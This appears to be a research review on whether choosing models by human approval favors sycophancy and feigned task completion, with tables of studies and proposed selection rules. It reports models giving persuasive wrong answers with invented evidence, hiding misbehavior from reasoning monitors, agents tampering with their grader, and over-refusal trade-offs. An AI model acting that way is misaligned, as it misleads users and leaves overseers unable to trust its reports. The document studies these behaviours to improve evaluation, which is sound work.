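| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong work not accepted, before training | Wrong work not accepted, after training |
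|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, reward model from Arena votes | 9.4 | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The last two columns are estimates of d, the chance that a rater notices. With L = 1 and u = 0.2, feigning is advantageous when d is below 40%. Training lowered d from above 40% to below it on both question tasks, but d stayed above 40% for the programs. So optimizing for raters' approval can itself make failures harder to notice, which means d isn't a fixed property of the raters.

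After training, models more often supported wrong answers with consistent arguments and convincing invented evidence. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the original reward, rather than training itself, caused the problem.

#### The critique

A 2026 critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports serious faults in the experiment's code. During training on the questions, the code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to find the answer. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

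Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Arena reward model, full passages and a newer language model that could reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and higher reward no longer came with lower accuracy. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy still did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, but not all of the original result.

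Wen and colleagues told the critics that the limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators also judge work without seeing everything. The critics reply that Wen and colleagues don't mention this choice in their paper and that a developer would treat it as a bug. They accept that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

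Chandna and colleagues' critique also has gaps. They did not repeat the human study, so we don't know whether people would have become better or worse at spotting the improved model's remaining errors. They also did not retrain models with the other reward model or on the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

The faults weaken the study as evidence about typical training but make it more relevant to impossible tasks. A model that sees only a fragment of a story can't know the answer, and the honest reply is that the passage is incomplete. The task required a choice between two options, so the model couldn't say this and could earn a reward only by guessing and arguing well. Training under those conditions produced more persuasive wrong answers. This doesn't show that a model would do the same if it could earn a reward for reporting the problem.

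### Penalties on disclosure

Raters can also discourage disclosure directly if they mark down a model for admitting to something they would otherwise have missed. The model can then avoid the penalty by changing either its behavior or what it says about that behavior.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how the model reached its answer. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalized models for misbehavior visible in their reasoning. Under strong optimization, the models learned to hide the misbehavior instead of stopping it.

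Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 40 of 100 tasks and mentions them in 30. If a penalty leads it to mention them in only 10 while still taking them in 40, a developer who counts mentions could wrongly conclude that shortcuts fell by two thirds.

Baker and colleagues' experiment shows concealment more clearly than Wen and colleagues' study, because the models kept misbehaving after the misbehavior no longer showed in their reasoning. But the concealment was in the reasoning rather than in a report to a user, and the researchers trained models rather than choosing among finished ones. Applying the result to evaluator approval also requires assuming that raters penalize admissions similarly. The voters in Pasch's data did so only mildly when the model still attempted the task.

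### How recent models behave

If pressure for approval had made quiet noncompliance common, we would expect to find it in recent models. A 2026 capability evaluation at OpenAI, which Lo and Zhao also cite, may be one case. It involved roughly 1,200 AI agents, and much of their activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

An agent that fools its grader can get credit for work it hasn't done, much like a model that presents half the tests as a finished job. But these agents were graded by a system, not by people who might like or dislike a reply, so the case doesn't show that pressure for human approval caused their behavior.

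The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found evidence against the hypothesis. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company. Some of the research was meant to change models' values or reduce their self-preservation, sometimes in the model doing the work. Every scenario gave the model a chance to do the job badly without saying so.

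Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged some cases, but every one that human reviewers checked was a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused openly rather than pretending to cooperate, for example when the research would reduce models' autonomy.

This counts against the idea that modern training generally teaches models to pretend to comply when they object to a task. It is weaker evidence about tasks that a model is willing but unable to do, where the failure may be a careless omission rather than sabotage. The models may also have behaved better because they suspected a test. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be being tested in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it, compared with 12.7% and 17.1% for the early Opus 4.5. Souly and colleagues add that their scenarios could have missed a model that sabotages research only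 when it is very confident that nobody would catch it.

### How close the evidence comes

The hypothesis concerns cases where humans give the approval, the choice is between finished candidates, and the model conceals what it left undone. Each piece of evidence covers only some of these conditions.

| Evidence | Who or what judged | Selection or training | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasch on Arena votes | Human voters | Neither | Refused openly |
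| Nahar and colleagues | Human raters | Neither | Plain error or open refusal |
| Zheng and colleagues | Human raters | Neither | Hid a refusal, as the researchers had specified |
| Kireyev | Users' next actions | Neither | Refused openly |
| Wen and colleagues | Reward models and simple tests, then human raters | Training | Made persuasive errors, with invented evidence |
| Baker and colleagues, cited by Lo and Zhao | Penalty on visible misbehavior | Training | Concealed misbehavior in its reasoning |
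| OpenAI's 2026 evaluation, cited by Lo and Zhao | Grading system | Cause unknown | Worked on fooling or tampering with the grader |
| Souly and colleagues | Automated grader and human reviewers | Neither | Refused openly, without sabotage |

No study here isolates selection on human approval as the cause of quiet noncompliance. The closest evidence about raters is Zheng and colleagues' finding that people preferred a hidden refusal to an open one, and the closest evidence about models is Baker and colleagues' experiment. Linking the two requires the untested assumption that human preferences for hidden refusals are strong and consistent enough to change how models report their work.

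Some researchers expect such a link on theoretical grounds. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, argue that some good work can't be told apart from a convincing imitation by a single score. They place sycophancy at the lowest of four levels of exploitation, and selective compliance and concealed errors at the third. They say models move up these levels as they become more capable and optimization gets stronger. If that is right, sycophancy could be an early sign of concealment. But the four levels organize findings from different models, and don't show that selecting a more sycophantic model also selects one that hides more.

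A direct test would give several finished candidates a mix of possible and impossible tasks in an environment that records everything they do. Raters would see only the replies. Researchers could then check whether the best-liked candidate falsely claims to have finished tasks more often than the average candidate does. They could repeat the choice with raters who also see the records, which would raise d while leaving the candidates and tasks unchanged. If approval had been favoring feigning because raters couldn't see it, the advantage of feigning should shrink or reverse.

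## Ways of selecting models that separate competence from deference

Different selection rules can pick different models from the same candidates. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used standing instructions to create different versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, and compared four versions in all. The baseline had no special instructions. The objective version put accuracy before agreement but stayed respectful. The soft sycophantic version gently supported the user, and the hard sycophantic version agreed even when the facts contradicted the user. In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one version and rated it on five-point scales.

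| Version | Satisfaction compared with objective | Correct answers under repeated pressure | Correct answers without pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 0 | 81.9% | 53.0% |
| Baseline | +0.64 | 59.6% | 54.3% |
| Soft sycophantic | +0.47 | 44.7% | 53.6% |
| Hard sycophantic | +0.52 | 8.7% | 53.6% |

A developer who chose by satisfaction would keep the baseline. A developer who chose by the ordinary knowledge test in the last column would also keep it, though the baseline leads there by only about a point. The objective version does better only on the test in which a simulated user keeps pressing for a different answer.

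These ratings don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because participants were discussing opinions and the accuracy figures come from separate tests. The instructions also changed the model's tone, as well as how much it agreed. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the versions. The task was fairly easy, and an AI grader found no significant difference between versions in the quality of the final emails.

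### Who does the rating

The simplest remedy is to have someone other than the prompt's writer judge the answers, which addresses the raters' bias directly. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the same person writes a prompt and judges the answers. Raters may favor answers that match their own beliefs, and someone who blames the date parser in a prompt usually believes it is at fault.

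Suppose people who hold a misconception prefer an agreeing answer 70% of the time, and everyone else prefers it 35% of the time. If the people who wrote the prompts hold the misconception and judge the answers themselves, the agreeing answer wins 70% of comparisons. If independent raters judge instead and 30% of them share the misconception, the agreeing answer wins only 45.5%, so the reward model learns to favor correction. But if 80% of them share it, the agreeing answer still wins 63%. Independent raters therefore help least with the most common misconceptions.

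Nobody appears to have tested the conjecture directly. The datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared differ in their prompts and replies as well as in who rated them. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) suggests that outsiders may notice sycophancy more easily because nobody is flattering them, but its studies used only outside judges, and it leaves the comparison with users to future work. Research on job interviews weakly supports the same idea.

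Observers also know less about whether an answer helped, because they can't tell whether the fix worked on the user's computer or whether the advice suited the user's life. In the selection formula, this would lower the weight on competence (a) as well as on deference (b). If a fell from 0.5 to 0.3 and b from 0.3 to 0.1, the best-liked of ten candidates would gain 0.18 standard deviations of deference instead of 0.46, but only 0.53 of competence instead of 0.77.

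### What raters judge

A developer can also keep the same raters and change what they judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend sorting preference data by whether the user's claim is valid, then reweighting it so that pressure to agree isn't concentrated in cases where users need correction. They warn that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree in general.

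Tests with known answers can also favor deference. Suppose one model always agrees with the user, and another judges 90% of claims correctly whether the user is right or wrong. If users are right in 95 of 100 test questions, the first model scores 95 and the second 90. If users are right in only 50, the models score 50 and 90. Checking answers against the truth keeps raters' preferences out of the score, but it exposes deference only if enough of the users in the test are wrong.

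Sorting claims and replies takes judgment, and people don't always agree. In a pilot for *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, three annotators used written rules to classify 48 conversations as sycophantic, not sycophantic or indeterminate. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.67. Alpha was only 0.46 for whether the user had expressed a belief or preference, though that question seems simpler.

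#### Ratings after the outcome

Raters can also wait until they know how the advice turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a small model that advised shoppers, one trained on ratings given right after the conversation and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome. A language model played the rater in both cases.

In an experiment, 200 people had to buy a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

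| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit is −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

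Immediate ratings are nearly the same for the two models, and slightly higher for the worse one. If that gap is real, a developer would need about 6,200 ratings per model to detect it reliably, and would then confidently choose the worse model. With ratings given after the outcome, about 25 per model would be enough to identify the better one.

Rating advice after its outcome is known reduces the reward for pleasing falsehoods. It also makes raters more likely to notice unfinished work, so false reports of success are rewarded less. But outcomes can be slow to appear, since a business plan may take years to fail. Simulated outcomes are faster, and Liang and colleagues point out that the adviser can't influence a simulation that never includes its advice. However, the simulation may be wrong, and they expect problems with many stages to need more elaborate simulations than a shopping trip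 does.

#### Accountable raters

Raters may judge more carefully if they have to answer for their accuracy. Peck and Levashina cite research finding that raters were more accurate when they were themselves judged on the performance of the people they rated. They expected impression management to work better in mock interviews than in real ones, where a bad hire reflects on the interviewer, and they found that it worked somewhat better. An earlier meta-analysis they cite found a slight difference in the other direction, with effects of 0.30 in the laboratory and 0.36 in the field.

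Accountability helps only if raters can find out what is true. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, readers and programmers earned more for correct judgments, but training the model still made its errors harder for them to recognize. Paying raters for accuracy therefore works best when they also have more time, access to sources or permission to run the program.

### Subtracting deference from the score

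If raters remain biased, a developer can correct their scores before using them. This leaves the bias in place but stops it from reaching the chosen model. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that keeps training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of each answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀))

Here β is again the training pressure, and r is an answer's reward. The average of e^(βr) is m₁ over the original model's agreeing answers and m₀ over its correcting ones. Of all models that agree with the false belief no more often than the original does, training with this penalty produces the one closest in KL divergence to the model ordinary training would have produced (Theorem 6). The penalty therefore preserves as much as possible of what else the model learned from the raters.

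In the earlier example, the model agreed in 20% of its answers, and each agreeing answer scored 0.2 higher than each correction. The penalty is therefore 0.2 at any pressure. With the penalty, the model still agrees 20% of the time at β = 10, compared with 65% without it.

When scores vary more, the penalty depends on the pressure. In the earlier example, where every agreeing answer scores 1 and a few corrections score 5, the penalty is 0.37 at β = 0.1. At β = 1 it is zero, because training already favors the corrections that score 5.

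The theorem limits only increases in agreement above the original model's level, so deference learned in pretraining remains. The penalty also requires a way to detect when a belief is false and when an answer agrees with it. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model as judge, a small trained classifier or a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations). They warn that any detector will make mistakes and that training may exploit those mistakes. For example, a model might call a false claim an open question instead of endorsing it outright. Choosing once among finished checkpoints would exploit a detector's errors less than a long training run would.

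They didn't test this penalty. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) had already tested a similar one with best-of-N sampling, which generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Papadatos and Freedman trained a probe to recognize sycophancy from a reward model's activations and subtracted the probe's score from the reward. A language model then wrote feedback on 300 poems, and the user sometimes said that they really liked or really disliked the poem. To measure sycophancy, the researchers took how often the feedback became more positive when the user liked the poem and subtracted how often it did when the user disliked it.

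As N rose to 32, selection by the ordinary reward widened this gap and selection by the penalized reward narrowed it. The researchers scaled the penalty to vary three quarters as much as the ordinary reward between answers to the same poem, so the ordinary reward had more influence. They didn't check whether the chosen feedback was still useful, and they note that other researchers have found probes to be brittle. Liking a poem also isn't a false belief, so the experiment supports penalties in general more than the exact one in Theorem 6.

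A reward model made of readable parts would let a developer see the bias before correcting it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model with a separate weight for each rubric item to the preferences of the language model Gemma. Although Gemma had followed written principles that discouraged sycophancy, the fitted weight on sycophancy was still positive. Penalizing sycophancy made ratings of identical text depend less on whether the user said they liked it, both in all three models tested and for types of text left out of the training data.

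### Pass marks that approval cannot offset

If a developer only penalizes sycophancy, a sycophantic model can still win with enough votes. The developer can prevent this by excluding every model above a set rate of sycophancy before counting votes. OpenAI had no such limit for the GPT-4o update but later committed to letting personality problems block a launch.

A pass mark needs enough test prompts to be reliable. If a developer accepts at most 20 sycophantic answers in 200, and every candidate has a true rate of 12%, each has about a 22% chance of passing by luck. With ten candidates, the chance that at least one passes is about 92%. Retesting the winner on new prompts would catch most of these false passes.

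Developers need to score honest reporting separately, because a model can correct its users and still describe a half-finished job as done. One suitable measure is the share of unfinished tasks that a model reports as complete. Developers can calculate it only from records of what the model did, such as test results and changed files.

#### Credit for open objection

A developer can reduce what a model gains from false reports by giving more credit for objections and by checking whether the model did the work it reports. But giving too much credit for objections creates another problem.

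Suppose three candidates each attempt 100 tasks, 20 of which are impossible. A finished task scores 1, an admitted failure scores u, and a false report of success scores −1.

| Candidate | Finished | Admitted failures | False reports | Score if u = 0.3 | Score if u = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises everything | 75 | 0 | 25 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Reports honestly | 70 | 28 | 2 | 76.4 | 93.2 |
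| Gives up early | 40 | 60 | 0 | 58.0 | 94.0 |

The honest candidate wins easily when credit for declining tasks is moderate, but the candidate that gives up on half of the possible tasks comes out slightly ahead when credit is generous. A developer can prevent this by including tasks known to be possible and giving no credit for declining them. No published study appears to have tested credit for open objection together with checks of the finished work.

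### Overcorrection

A model can also become less sycophantic by ignoring people who are right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* tested how often models changed their answers when a user or a trustworthy source, such as a textbook, suggested a different one. The suggestion was correct for half of the questions. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's 78% of the time and the trustworthy source's 98% of the time. Opus therefore looks much better if only the user's suggestions are counted, even though it also resisted the trustworthy source.

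Simple instructions against sycophancy also made models less likely to follow trustworthy sources, even though the instructions mentioned only the user. Across the frontier models, the reduction in sycophancy correlated at 0.87 with the reduction in following trustworthy sources.

Training against sycophancy can overcorrect too, leaving models that reject valid corrections. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and had a user tentatively suggest the right answer. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting sycophancy accepted only 27 to 47% of these corrections. The paper's own method, which trains models to reason about their uncertainty, kept acceptance between 65 and 80% while reducing sycophancy. Yang and colleagues make overcorrection visible by counting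 changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right.

Reducing sycophancy also doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse more harmful requests. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* trained three models on sycophantic answers while artificially activating an internal feature associated with sycophancy. Because the feature was already active, training shifted the weights less toward sycophancy, and the models were less sycophantic once the researchers switched the feature off. Compared with ordinary training on the same answers, this method made the largest model 53.5 percentage points less sycophantic but raised its refusal rate for harmful requests by only 1.7 points. It made the smallest model 43 points less sycophantic but lowered its refusal rate by 7.1 points.

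The benefit was clearer when the user added pressure, such as praise or an appeal not to disappoint them. Ordinary training on sycophantic answers reduced refusal under pressure by 8 to 28 points. Selected checkpoints from the modified training refused 14 to 26 points more often than the ordinarily trained models. Some of these training settings were exploratory, so the gains may be smaller in a fresh test. A developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests still has to measure refusal separately.

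### Comparing the rules

The table uses the selection formula to compare several rules on the ten candidates from the earlier example, in which a is 0.5, b is 0.3, and competence and deference are independent. It gives the winner's expected gains in standard deviations. The figures for the rule that drops candidates are approximate and assume an accurate measure of deference.

| Rule | Competence | Deference |
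|---|---|---|
| Approval alone | +0.77 | +0.46 |
| Approval after dropping the two most deferential candidates | +0.72 | −0.04 |
| Approval with deference perfectly removed | +0.81 | 0 |
| Approval with twice the correct penalty | +0.77 | −0.46 |
| Approval with a penalty that also hits competence | +0.61 | 0 |
| Test correlating 0.8 with competence | +1.23 | 0 |
| The same test combined with approval | +1.27 | +0.12 |
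| Test correlating 0.4 with competence | +0.62 | 0 |
| The weaker test combined with approval | +0.90 | +0.34 |

Perfectly removing the effect of deference from approval scores adds only 0.04 to the gain in competence, because deference accounts for 9% of the variation in approval. The main reason to remove it is to avoid choosing a more deferential model. To gain much more competence, a developer has to measure competence better.

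The fifth rule counts half of each unit of competence as deference, as a detector might if it penalized agreement with users who are right. The developer then avoids extra deference but ends up with a less competent model than approval alone would have chosen.

#### The case for keeping approval

In this example, any test that correlates less than 0.5 with competence is a worse guide than approval alone. Many tests may fall below that, because it is hard to write an answer key for whether an explanation suits a beginner or a letter has the right tone. The people who asked for the explanation or letter can judge these qualities. Combining approval with the weaker test raises the gain in competence from 0.62 to 0.90, but most of the extra deference returns unless the developer also corrects for it.

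Raters' preference for agreement is also partly justified, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Low ratings for a blunt model can be informative too. The people who felt less respected by the objective version in Naveed and Fain's study may have been objecting to needless harshness, which can make users stop listening even when the answer is correct.

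Users also notice faults that nobody thought to test for. Public complaints exposed GPT-4o's flattery after OpenAI's tests had missed it. A sensible compromise is to test competence first, then require models to pass tests for sycophancy, overcorrection and honest reporting, and use approval to choose among the remaining models.

### An experiment on the whole chain

To test the hypothesis, researchers would need to apply every selection rule to the same pool of checkpoints. Each checkpoint should come from a separate training run, with some runs using different preference data, so that the checkpoints differ in both competence and deference. Researchers could draw many sets of ten from this pool, but the precision of the results would depend on the number of runs, not the number of draws.

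Every candidate model would do the same two kinds of task. In the first, a user would state a correct opinion, a wrong opinion, or none. The second would be the mix of possible and impossible jobs proposed earlier, such as repairing a program and testing every function, with each action logged.

The number of candidates the experiment needs depends largely on the share of jobs that are impossible. Under the earlier assumptions about false assurances, if a tenth of the jobs are impossible, the correlation between approval and the habit of giving such assurances is only 0.08. Detecting that reliably would take about 1,200 candidates. If half of the jobs have an impossible part, the correlation is 0.4 and about 47 candidates are enough.

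Researchers would randomly assign each pair of replies to the person who wrote the prompt, to an observer who sees only the replies, or to an observer who also sees the logs and the final result. Comparing the first two groups would test the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own prompts. Comparing the two groups of observers would show how much approval changes when raters can see the logs and the final result.

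The researchers would set the selection rules in advance: random choice, approval from each group of raters, approval with a penalty for agreement, approval among models that first reach the pass marks, and a correctness test. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* is a partial example, but it checked answer quality on the same prompts it used to rank checkpoints. A stricter design would measure every outcome on new prompts.

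Hidden checks would then compare the models chosen under each rule with the average candidate. They would measure how often models answer correctly, change right answers to wrong ones and wrong answers to right ones, refuse harmful requests, and report unfinished work as complete. Neither the raters nor the people applying the rules would see these results beforehand.

If the hypothesis is right, the winners on ordinary approval will be more deferential than average and will gain less competence than the winners on the correctness test. They will also report unfinished work as complete more often, and this difference will shrink when raters can see the logs. If the winners are more deferential but report their work as honestly as the average candidate, approval favors deference without favoring quiet noncompliance. If they are no more deferential than average, the hypothesis fails for that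 pool, and the ratings would show whether the raters were unbiased or other qualities outweighed their bias.
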